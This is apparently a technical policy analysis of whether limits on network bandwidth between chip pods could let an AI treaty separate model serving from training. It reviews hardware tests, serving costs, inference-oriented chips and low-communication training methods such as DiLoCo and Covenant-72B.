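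By these figures, the slow network cables that Scher and colleagues mention in their treaty draft would also have to be slower than standard ones. A standard Ethernet cable carries at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the suggested limit and nearly ten times the traffic of the low-communication run. Scher and Thiergart expected to need stricter limits than standard cables provide, and they cited an experiment in which researchers trained a small model efficiently over 500 Mb/s links.

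### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the results of a hardware test in July 2026. Scher, who had co-written the original calculation, supervised their work. The test used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the servers. Software on each server counted the bytes crossing the link and sent the figures to a database, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold.

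For the forbidden activity, they trained two language models further on ordinary text: an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and a mixture-of-experts model, which is built from many sub-networks. For the permitted activity, they ran a 70-billion-weight model that wrote text, a second model that generated images and a third that made five-second videos. They also trained the 8-billion-weight Llama with DiLoCo, a method in which each node trains on its own for many steps, in this run 500, before the nodes combine their results.

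| Activity | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text serving | About 10 KB/s |

Ordinary training sent at least 200,000 times as much data as text serving. The mixture-of-experts model gave similar results to the other model, which matters because many of the largest models are of this type. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their threshold at 1 MB/s, which is above every rate measured for serving and far below every rate measured for training. They add that a hard limit at the same rate would keep forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

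The gap might be narrower in other setups, for two reasons. First, the training software in this test split the model's weights between the nodes and gathered them again at each step, so the link carried weights as well as gradients. Second, the text model was lightly loaded. In the comparison with images, for instance, it received one request every two seconds and wrote about 500 words in reply, while a busy commercial server would send much more.

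DiLoCo cut the total traffic of a run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The software still detected the run, because bursts of 150 MB/s are unlike text traffic. A hard limit would have slowed this run less than ordinary training. At 1 MB/s, 100 gigabytes take about 28 hours to transfer, while the ordinary run moved its 10 terabytes at 2 GB/s in about an hour and a half. By this rough estimate, the limit would make the job about twenty times longer, a serious obstacle but well short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart wanted. The test used an 8-billion-weight model on four chips, so it is weak evidence about a frontier run in either direction. It also covered only a basic form of DiLoCo, without the hundredfold compression that the 2024 calculation allows for.

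The report of the test gives too little attention to images. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that image and video generation need less communication than training, which was true on their machines. Video needed less bandwidth than images because the chips compute for a long time before sending anything. But image generation reached 700 KB/s on a node with two older chips making one image every two seconds, already more than five times the limit suggested in 2024. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a pod of 128 would peak at around 45 MB/s, more than three times what Scher and Thiergart's low-communication training run needs.

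A limit on the data rate alone might therefore not separate serving from training for image generation. Scher and Thiergart foresaw some difficulty with images and suggested either restricting most pods to text and placing the rest under additional oversight, or compressing images on one side of the slow link and restoring them on the other. Compression could help considerably, since images in common formats often shrink to a tenth of their size with little visible loss. Text-only pods are simpler, but they would suit a treaty better than they would suit companies, whose models now routinely read and produce images.

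### Who controls the meter

The test has other limits, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list. Its models fitted on one or two chips, whereas commercial services often spread a model over dozens of chips on many nodes and divide the work in several ways at once. The links inside each node were about twenty times slower than in a proper training cluster. The test also did not cover uses outside AI, such as weather simulation, or much of what AI companies do with their chips besides final training and serving, such as the experiments that take up a large share of capacity.

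The most serious limitation is that the monitoring software ran on machines that the inspected party would control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the software trivially spoofable and say this implementation is not fit for real use. They think it could serve as a voluntary measure within one country, for a company that wants to show good faith. Governments that distrust each other need to take the measurements with equipment that neither can secretly alter.

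A second prototype from 2026 goes some way towards this. Amodo Design, which builds and tests equipment for verifying AI workloads, limited the bandwidth of individual trays, the shelves of chips that slide into a rack. It used data processing units, programmable network processors that sit between a server's network connection and its main processor, and showed that a device can impose a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who worked at the same time and measured what a limit would have to let through, regard Amodo's success as further evidence that such limits are practical.

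Limiting traffic is easier than recording it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of devices that compute a short fingerprint of everything that crosses a link, so that inspectors can later check it against the operator's account. On a 400 Gb/s link, a data processing unit reached only about 162 Gb/s with its built-in accelerator, and Amodo concluded that it was unsuitable. A server with a powerful general-purpose processor kept up when packets were of realistic size, but each link would need such a server. A limiter only has to count bytes and hold back the excess. If inspectors wanted both, the limiter would also make recording much easier, because a link held to 1 MB/s carries 50,000 times less data than one running at 400 Gb/s.

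Network taps copy the contents of traffic for inspection. They can reveal things that a limiter can't, such as which of two models a pod is running. However, the operator must accept that somebody will examine its traffic, and the hardware is less mature. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unresolved problems with splitting optical signals and asks whether factories could produce enough secure devices in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on existing hardware that only serves models.

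### Faster serving and a narrower gap

The calculation from 2024 is already out of date in one respect: chips now serve models much faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a new estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. They assume that a chip handles up to about 10,000 tokens a second, compared with about 310 in the earlier calculation. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips then needs

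72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s.

This is eleven times the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed. It is also slightly above the 1 to 10 Mb/s (at most 1.25 MB/s) that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend as a starting point. They would let an operator with unusual needs negotiate a higher limit. They estimate that a busy operator with good hardware might be the usual case.

Training traffic has not grown as much as serving traffic. With a step every ten seconds, training DeepSeek-R1 would send about 134 GB/s of gradients in each direction, almost the same as Llama. That is still roughly 100,000 times the serving traffic. But after the 10,000-fold allowance for low-communication methods, training needs 13.4 MB/s, less than ten times the 1.4 MB/s needed for serving. In 2024 the ratio was about 150. A limit just high enough for serving would now make such a training run take less than ten times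 as long, so the 67-day run would take under two years.

This comparison relies on one rough estimate built on another. A rate of 10,000 tokens a second is near the top of what current hardware achieves, and most pods would need less. Both calculations also assume 16 or 17 bits per token, but Scher and Thiergart believe that operators could compress text to less than one. At one bit per token, the 72 chips would need only 90 KB/s and would fit under the original limit. This compression takes some computing at both ends of the link, but a treaty could reasonably require it, and it would restore most of the lost margin.

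Lucid Computing is developing its own limiter. Its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* defines a pod as a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips and recommends a limit of 1 Gb/s, a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. This limit would hardly inconvenience anyone who serves models, but it would also allow the low-communication training run that Scher and Thiergart wanted to stop, which needs only about a tenth of that bandwidth.

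| Link to the pod | Data per second | Time to move 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fast link, 400 Gb/s | 50 GB | 16 seconds |
| Lucid Computing, 1 Gb/s | 125 MB | 1.8 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 8 Mb/s | 1 MB | 9.4 days |
| Scher and Thiergart, 1 Mb/s | 125 KB | 75 days |

Lucid Computing accepts this because its design has a narrower purpose, which is to prevent the training of models at least ten times larger than today's. It offers weaker assurance about models smaller than the current frontier. The design can rely on memory as well as bandwidth. A rack with just enough memory to serve a current model can't hold one ten times the size, and training needs six to ten times more memory per weight than serving does. A full copy of the larger model in training would fill about 60 racks, and all traffic between them would have to use slow links. When the company published the design,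 it had not yet built the system or let anyone try to defeat it.

Besides limiting bandwidth, the design would allow pods only to answer requests. To search the web or run a program, a model would send a description of the task out of the pod. A separate machine would do the work and return the result as a new request. Lucid Computing considers this the heaviest burden on developers but thinks most could adapt with modest changes.

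### Training inside one pod

Training all the weights of a model in the ordinary way, across many groups of chips, involves sending at least about 100,000 times as much data as serving text requires. Scher and Thiergart calculated this for a very large model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured it for small ones. Only a large error in either result would overturn the conclusion that a bandwidth limit can separate training from serving. How long the limit would delay a developer who economises on communication is much less certain, because the delay depends on a margin that has ranged from about 150 to less than 10 under different assumptions about serving.

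Neither piece of work shows that a bandwidth limit would hold against a government determined to get around it. They also don't test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of serving, or training methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that limits may not be effective against these kinds of training.

A bandwidth limit between pods also has no effect on training within a single pod. At half its peak speed, a pod of 128 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft in less than two days, the draft's 10²³ limit on further training of old models in 18 days, and the 10²⁴ threshold for its ban on new models in about six months. A rack of 72 newer chips would be even faster. Limits between pods are therefore best suited to a high training ceiling, such as the 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, which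 would take one pod of H100s about 500 years to reach.

Smaller pods would make training slower. Four H100s would need almost 16 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They also have only 320 gigabytes of fast memory in total, too little to hold Llama 3.1 405B at its usual precision. Scher and Thiergart note that a treaty could deliberately use pods this small to stop people from running very large models as well as training them. A treaty meant to keep existing models in service would have to allow pods that can run them. About ten chips would have been enough to hold the best models of the time, but Scher and Thiergart chose 128 because larger groups serve each user more efficiently.

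## The objection that commercial serving needs large, fast networks

Scher and Thiergart allowed 128 chips in a pod so that it could serve large models efficiently. Commercial serving has since changed. Operators now spread one model over dozens or hundreds of chips, process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, and send gigabytes of intermediate results between the two. Industry can therefore object that any pod small enough, or link slow enough, to prevent training would make today's services much more expensive or slower, and would make the largest models impossible to serve.

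### Why one model occupies so many chips

The minimum number of chips needed to serve a model depends on memory. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 13 H100s, or six of Nvidia's newer B200s, just to hold its weights at two bytes each. Recent open models are larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of a server with eight B200s.

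Operators use more chips than this minimum because decoding leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. To write a token, the chip reads weights from memory and does only about two operations per byte, while an H100 could do nearly 600 in that time. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that an H100 needs about 150 simultaneous users to stay busy with an ordinary model.

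Mixture-of-experts models need many more simultaneous users to keep a chip busy. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert processes tokens from an average of one thirty-second of the users, and an H100 needs about 4,700 users. A server with eight H100s can hold the caches of only about 2,200 long conversations. In one measurement that Yuan and Long cite, such a server generated 620 tokens a second and used 0.6% of its computing power.

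Expert parallelism solves this, because each chip holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from thousands of users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's production system, which runs on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. The system processes prompts on groups of 32 chips and generates answers on groups of 144, so each chip in the larger group holds about two experts from each layer. Each of those chips generates about 1,850 tokens a second. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites an even larger DeepSeek unit, with 32 chips for processing prompts and 320 for generating answers.

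An independent team got similar results with fewer chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the open-source serving software SGLang, describes a system of 96 H100s in which each eight-chip server generated 22,300 tokens a second, 36 times the output of the lone server.

The price of expert parallelism is heavy traffic between chips. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, work out how far the network limits its speed. They suppose that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. In every layer, each token goes to nine experts (eight chosen ones and one that all tokens share) as about 7,000 numbers of one byte each, and comes back as 7,000 numbers of two bytes each. The chip therefore has to move

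(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 MB

for each layer. At 50 GB/s, the speed of an ordinary data-centre network link, this takes 121 microseconds. The chip alternates between two such batches and the model has 61 layers, so a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds and no user can receive more than 67 tokens a second. Inside an Nvidia rack of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 GB/s, and the ceiling rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Both figures are theoretical, and real systems are slower.

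By the same calculation, if a treaty required a slow link between the experts, a single token would take more than an hour and a half, even if every chip had its own 1 Mb/s connection.

Better software reduces the need for bandwidth but does not remove it. DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into small groups so that the chips can compute with one group while exchanging tokens for the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that one gigabyte a second of bandwidth is then enough for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. At that ratio, an H100 working at full speed on 8-bit numbers still needs about 320 GB/s, over six times what an ordinary network link provides.

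### Reading on one machine, writing on another

Prefill, the reading of a prompt, keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while decoding, the writing of the answer, is mostly limited by memory. When the same chips do both, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. Most large operators therefore use separate groups of chips for prefill and decoding, each with a full copy of the model. The prefill group then has to send its KV cache to the decoding group.

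The cache is far bigger than the text it comes from, though designers have greatly shrunk it. Zhao and colleagues give sizes for two older models, and DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 890 bytes per token for the company's September 2026 model. The table shows the resulting cache sizes for a prompt of 32,768 tokens, which is about 65 KB as plain text at two bytes per token.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for the prompt | Transfer at 1 Mb/s | Transfer at 1 Gb/s |
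|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 16.9 GB | 38 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 2.3 GB | 5 hours | 18 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 29 MB | 4 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

A busy service's network needs depend more on how fast it produces cache than on the size of one cache. Engineers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured this rate in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). Eight Nvidia H200s produced between about 1 and 60 gigabits of cache a second, depending on the model and the length of the prompts. With the most demanding model, 512 such chips would need 3.8 terabits a second of outgoing capacity. Operators have therefore usually kept the chips that process prompts on the same fast network as the chips that generate replies.

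Several racks can share the processing of a very long prompt. Each rack processes part of the text and exchanges cache data with the others, which shortens the user's wait for the first word. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, model a future system with 1,152 chips on one optical network, with links four times faster than today's. They estimate that it would process prompts 2.2 to 2.9 times faster than current racks. Their company, Lightmatter, sells optical links.

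### What smaller groups cost

Yuan and Long estimate that generating a million tokens with DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 on one server of eight H100s and $0.26 on 96 H100s, an 80-fold difference. This probably greatly overstates the penalty for using a single server. Their server has only 16 users, each receiving 17 tokens a second, while the 96-chip figure comes from a system running at full capacity. They also appear to assume that all 96 chips generate answers at the same speed, although some of the chips in the LMSYS test read prompts instead. And their paper argues for a rival chip aimed at small installations, which looks better the worse a single H100 server performs.

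SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, offers a fairer comparison. It tests the same models on servers of eight Nvidia B300s and on racks of 72 GB300s, which belong to the same generation and cost nearly the same per chip. The table combines results from its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, *Agentic Inference Costs* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The costs cover tokens read as well as tokens written, so they aren't comparable with Yuan and Long's.

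| Model and task | Speed for each user | B300 servers, per million tokens | GB300 rack, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Slow | $0.080 | $0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medium | $0.366 | $0.135 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fast | $0.651 | $0.667 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chat | 200 tokens a second | $1.410 | $2.096 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents | 50 tokens a second | $0.011 | $0.011 |

The rack is up to 2.7 times cheaper when it can serve many users in one large batch. When each user wants a fast answer, batches are small, and the rack has no advantage or does worse. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that new software let a single server of B200s generate up to 500 tokens a second for each user of a 744-billion-parameter model, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software.

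Some results favour the rack more strongly. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* argues that wide expert parallelism needs the rack's fast links and that racks beat any eight-chip server on the firm's DeepSeek-V4-Pro test. The firm's *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives the rack a sevenfold lead over B200 servers in one setting for agents, though the servers are slightly cheaper in two faster settings. That lead is hard to reconcile with the firm's test at 50 tokens a second, where B200s cost less than either of the newer products. The results evidently depend heavily on software and settings.

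Larger groups also have a drawback, because chips that share a job have to wait for one another at each exchange. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) finds that this waiting shifts the best group size towards fewer chips with more bandwidth each. Step-3's designers argue in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) that their way of dividing a model, with attention and experts on different chips, works efficiently with smaller groups than DeepSeek's method needs. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes serving that 1.6-trillion-weight model on groups of 16 and 32 H20s, a chip with reduced computing speed that Nvidia made for China.

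A treaty that limited pods to eight or sixteen recent chips would raise the cost of some high-volume services, perhaps two- or threefold, but the largest open models could still be served. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so nobody outside their developers can say whether those models could be served under the same limit.

### Which traffic has to leave the pod

The proposals slow only the traffic between pods. If each pod holds a whole copy of the model, all the traffic between the model's experts stays inside the pod, so most of the objection no longer applies.

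The KV cache can also stay inside the pod if both groups of chips fit there. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports running DeepSeek-V4-Pro this way in a single GB300 rack, using between 40 and 56 of its 72 chips. The largest setup had five groups of eight chips for reading prompts and one group of 16 for writing answers, and handled 2,626 requests at once. DeepSeek's older system, with groups of 32 and 144 chips, would not fit in a pod of 128, but the LMSYS version, which used 96, would.

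A bandwidth limit would prevent operators from linking different kinds of hardware over long distances. In the Moonshot study, a cluster of 32 H200s processes the longer half of the prompts and sends the caches over ordinary Ethernet to 64 H20s elsewhere. The engineers calculate that this setup serves 54% more requests than 96 H20s would. But H200s are more expensive, and at equal cost the gain is about 15%, which operators would lose under the limit.

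A treaty could not simply raise the limit to let caches be sent over the network, because the higher limit would no longer stop developers who train with little communication. The Moonshot link carries about 13 Gb/s (1.6 GB/s) on average, over 120 times what Scher and Thiergart's low-communication training run needs. Ordinary training at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would still run about 80 times too slowly over such a link, but a developer who used less communication would hardly be slowed.

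Stored caches cause a subtler difficulty. An agent calls its model again after every step, and each call repeats nearly all the earlier text. In the *ISER-MoE* test, about 95% of the text the model had to read was already in a cache. DeepSeek keeps such caches for at least 72 hours. If an agent's next call went to a different pod, the operator could not move the cache there, and the new pod would have to read the whole history again, about twenty times as much text. The operator would therefore need to store caches on drives inside each pod and send every call in a session to the same pod. This would make it harder to balance the load between pods and to replace a broken one, but neither problem seems severe.

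Long prompts are slowed more, because a pod behind a slow link has to read a million-token prompt alone. A treaty that does not restrict traffic inside pods would still allow some of the speed that Madhavan and colleagues predict, because their faster links more than double the output of a single rack of 72 chips for prompts of 8,000 tokens. Their gains for longer prompts come partly from spreading the work over many racks. Their model changes link speed and pod size together, so it does not isolate the effect of a limit on pod size.

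### Training inside a larger pod

If industry persuaded governments to allow larger pods, it would also get more training capacity inside each one, which a limit on traffic between pods does not touch. A pod of 128 H100s working at 40% of its peak for 100 days performs

128 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is a little under half of 10²⁴, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft bans new training runs. The table repeats the calculation for pods that operators have built or want, using the chip speeds that Xu and colleagues list.

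| Pod | Numbers | FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 16-bit | 4.4 × 10²³ | 229 |
| One rack of 72 B200s | 16-bit | 5.6 × 10²³ | 179 |
| One rack of 72 B200s | 8-bit | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 89 |
| Huawei's CloudMatrix384, with 384 Ascend 910Cs | 16-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 97 |
| DeepSeek's larger unit, with 352 H800s | 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 83 |
| Lightmatter's 1,152 chips, if they were B200s | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 |

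The 8-bit rows matter most for recent hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts operations in whatever format the developer used. Reaching 40% of peak speed is harder with 8-bit numbers, so a developer would probably need more than 89 days. Even so, a developer could break the ban within a few months using a single rack of the kind that companies now install for serving.

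DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash gives an idea of what such a rack could produce. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens, using about 16 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, the training took roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks but trails them on tasks that require scientific expertise. One rack of B200s would need about 13 months to do the same amount of training, and a pod of 1,152 B200s would need 24 days.

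Memory would not prevent it. Xu and colleagues calculate that 45 B200s have enough memory for everything that must be stored for each weight when training Llama 3.1 405B. At the same amount of memory per weight, V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion weights in total, would need 83. That is slightly more than one rack, but DeepSeek's training methods store less per weight, and newer chips have more memory.

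A treaty could limit a pod's total computing speed instead of its number of chips. For a pod running at 40% utilization to need at least a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, its peak speed would have to stay below about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That allows 80 H100s or 35 B200s, but only 17 B200s if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers. Commercial serving would still be possible under this limit, since an eight-chip server can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a competitive price. The limit would require breaking up the large racks that Nvidia now sells or switching off most of their chips.

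### Chips sold for inference

A treaty would be easier to make work if chips that serve models were bad at training them. Some of the chips sold or announced for inference in 2025 and 2026 come close to this, but others are as good at training as any on the market.

Google presented its TPU v7 in 2025 as a chip for the age of inference, but owners could also use it to train large models. By Xu and colleagues' figures, 7,925 TPU v7s could train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days, a job that would take 8,125 B200s.

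Groq and Cerebras sell chips that generate text very quickly because all their memory is on the chip. A Groq chip has only 230 megabytes, so an operator needs about 1,700 chips to hold DeepSeek-R1 at four bits per weight. Together these chips have the arithmetic throughput of more than 300 H100s, but training takes about thirty times as much memory per weight as serving at four bits, so the operator would need tens of thousands of chips to train a model of that size. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, and nine of them can hold DeepSeek-R1. On paper, those nine have the arithmetic throughput of over 1,100 H100s and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month, but their memory could hold only a model of up to about 25 billion weights during training.

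Skymizer's HTX-301, the chip Yuan and Long argue for, is much closer to inference-grade hardware. It combines cheap, plentiful memory with very little arithmetic capacity, 3.68 trillion operations a second. A $28,000 machine with 16 of these chips can run DeepSeek-R1 for two users at about 20 tokens a second each. The same machine would take more than 1,300 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching the arithmetic capacity of 128 H100s would take about 34,000 HTX-301s, which would cost more than ten times as much as the H100s and would still lack fast links between them.

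Such a chip is slow at processing prompts, however. A prompt of 32,768 tokens takes DeepSeek-R1 about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Eight H100s could do this in a third of a second at their peak, while a card with eight HTX-301s would need 82 seconds. DeepSeek's engineers say that input increasingly dominates the work of agents, so this weakness affects the fastest-growing use.

Chips for reading prompts have the opposite design. The Moonshot engineers' example, Nvidia's Rubin CPX, is built for long prompts and can do a lot of arithmetic, which training also needs. A treaty could restrict its connections to other chips instead. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes running prefill, the prompt-reading stage, on older chips with weaker connections because Huawei's engineers find it "largely indifferent to interconnect bandwidth". An inference-grade standard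 might therefore allow chips with a lot of memory and little arithmetic, along with a small number of fast, poorly connected chips.

Yuan and Long divide a chip's computing speed by its memory, which suggests how drafters could define the first type. Data-centre chips with conventional memory have about 5 to 14 trillion operations a second per gigabyte, and the HTX-301 has about 0.1 trillion. If a treaty set the limit at one trillion, a machine with 800 gigabytes would compute more slowly than a single H100 and would need about a century to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That machine could hold the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at four bits each and read a long prompt in several seconds, which many users would accept. In Yuan and Long's comparison, only the HTX-301 and a few desktop and laptop machines meet this limit, so operators would have to replace nearly all the hardware that now serves the largest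 models.

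## The objection that training needs less and less communication

A limit on traffic between pods works only if training one model across many pods requires heavy traffic between them. If developers later find a way to do it while exchanging very little data, the limit will no longer stop them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI treaties, treats this as the strongest sceptical argument in the literature and warns that frontier training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

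Inspectors can slow the links only of pods they know about. The owner of undeclared chips can use any connection they can buy. Most published experiments used fairly fast links, so they are more relevant to undeclared chips than to a treaty's capped pods.

### Hundreds of steps between exchanges

In ordinary training, copies of a model exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each group of chips train its own copy for many steps on its own share of the text. Each group then calculates how much each weight has changed since the last exchange. The groups average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and resume training from it.

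DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, because Douillard, Feng and colleagues (*DiLoCo*, 2023) found that it gave better models than plain averaging. They tested the method at Google DeepMind on models of 60 to 400 million weights. With eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, a model of 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

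The largest model in these earlier results had a thousandth of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the result at 150 million weights and trained a model across three countries. Scher and Thiergart note that at 1.1 billion weights, the same group's method performed slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. Developers of larger models have since chosen intervals of 100 steps or fewer.

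### Sending less each time

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends updates for the whole model at once. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each exchange would be 810 gigabytes, no matter how infrequent the exchanges were. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the method's exchanges as bandwidth-heavy.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a remedy that divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while the chips keep training. The latest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), uses 24 fragments and sends one at each step, so each weight is exchanged once every 24 steps. Groups of chips also no longer wait for one another, because a central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and sends back the combined result.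 With eight groups, this matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights.

Developers can also compress the data they send. Douillard, Rush and colleagues shortened each number from 16 bits to 4, which raised the model's prediction error by 0.09%. Shortening to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%, so this kind of compression soon reaches its limit.

SparseLoCo, the method of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), goes further by sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the version they used. From each block of 4,096 values a group sends 64, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

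64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits.

The group keeps whatever it did not send and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. This is why two bits can work here even though they failed in Google's test.

Lidin and colleagues put the saving at more than 146-fold. That figure fits a comparison with 32-bit numbers, which would take 131,072 bits per block. Scher and Thiergart counted gradients at 16 bits, which makes the saving 73-fold. The groups exchanged changes every 30 steps, which saves another 30-fold and brings the total to about 2,200-fold. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a 10,000-fold saving, which looked speculative at the time and is still well above what anyone has shown on a model of this size.

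### Models trained over the internet

Without methods that reduce communication, training a large model over home internet connections would take far too long. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion weights.

With them, the record model size has risen quickly. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, had 10 billion weights. Consilience, from Nous Research's Psyche network, had 40 billion. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion, followed in March 2026. The table compares these models with two trained in ordinary clusters. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues and are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. The FLOP figures are based on six operations per weight per token.

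| Model | Trained | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
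| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as centrally trained models of its size. It does somewhat better on MMLU and worse on some tests of common sense, and its chat version scores 64% on school mathematics, against 79% for K2's. The models were trained on different text, so small differences are weak evidence about the training method. But both comparison models were already old. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Its training took about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025, and about half the amount above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training.

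Up to 20 participants at a time contributed, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. In each round they computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the link speeds as 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. At the stated compression, a participant would upload about 2 gigabytes a round, which takes nearly two and a half minutes at 110 Mb/s. Downloading the changes from 19 others would take ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The actual links may have been several times faster than stated, closer to a data centre's outside connection than to a household's.

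Others have announced larger models. 0G, which promotes a framework called DiLoCoX, says its 2025 demonstration used a model with 107 billion weights and cut communication 357-fold, though it contrasts this with Covenant-72B, which it describes as a finished model that anyone can download. Macrocosmos announced distributed training at the scale of 100 billion weights in *Orion-100B*. The company also points out that every participant in the earlier runs had to hold the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limited the model's size.

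### Links between data centres

Google has gone furthest with fast links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than ordinary methods would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gb/s, while ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s.

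Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a much larger run, which would train a model of 72 trillion weights across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) describes Epoch AI's example as 23 large data centres connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI concluded that this was technically feasible.

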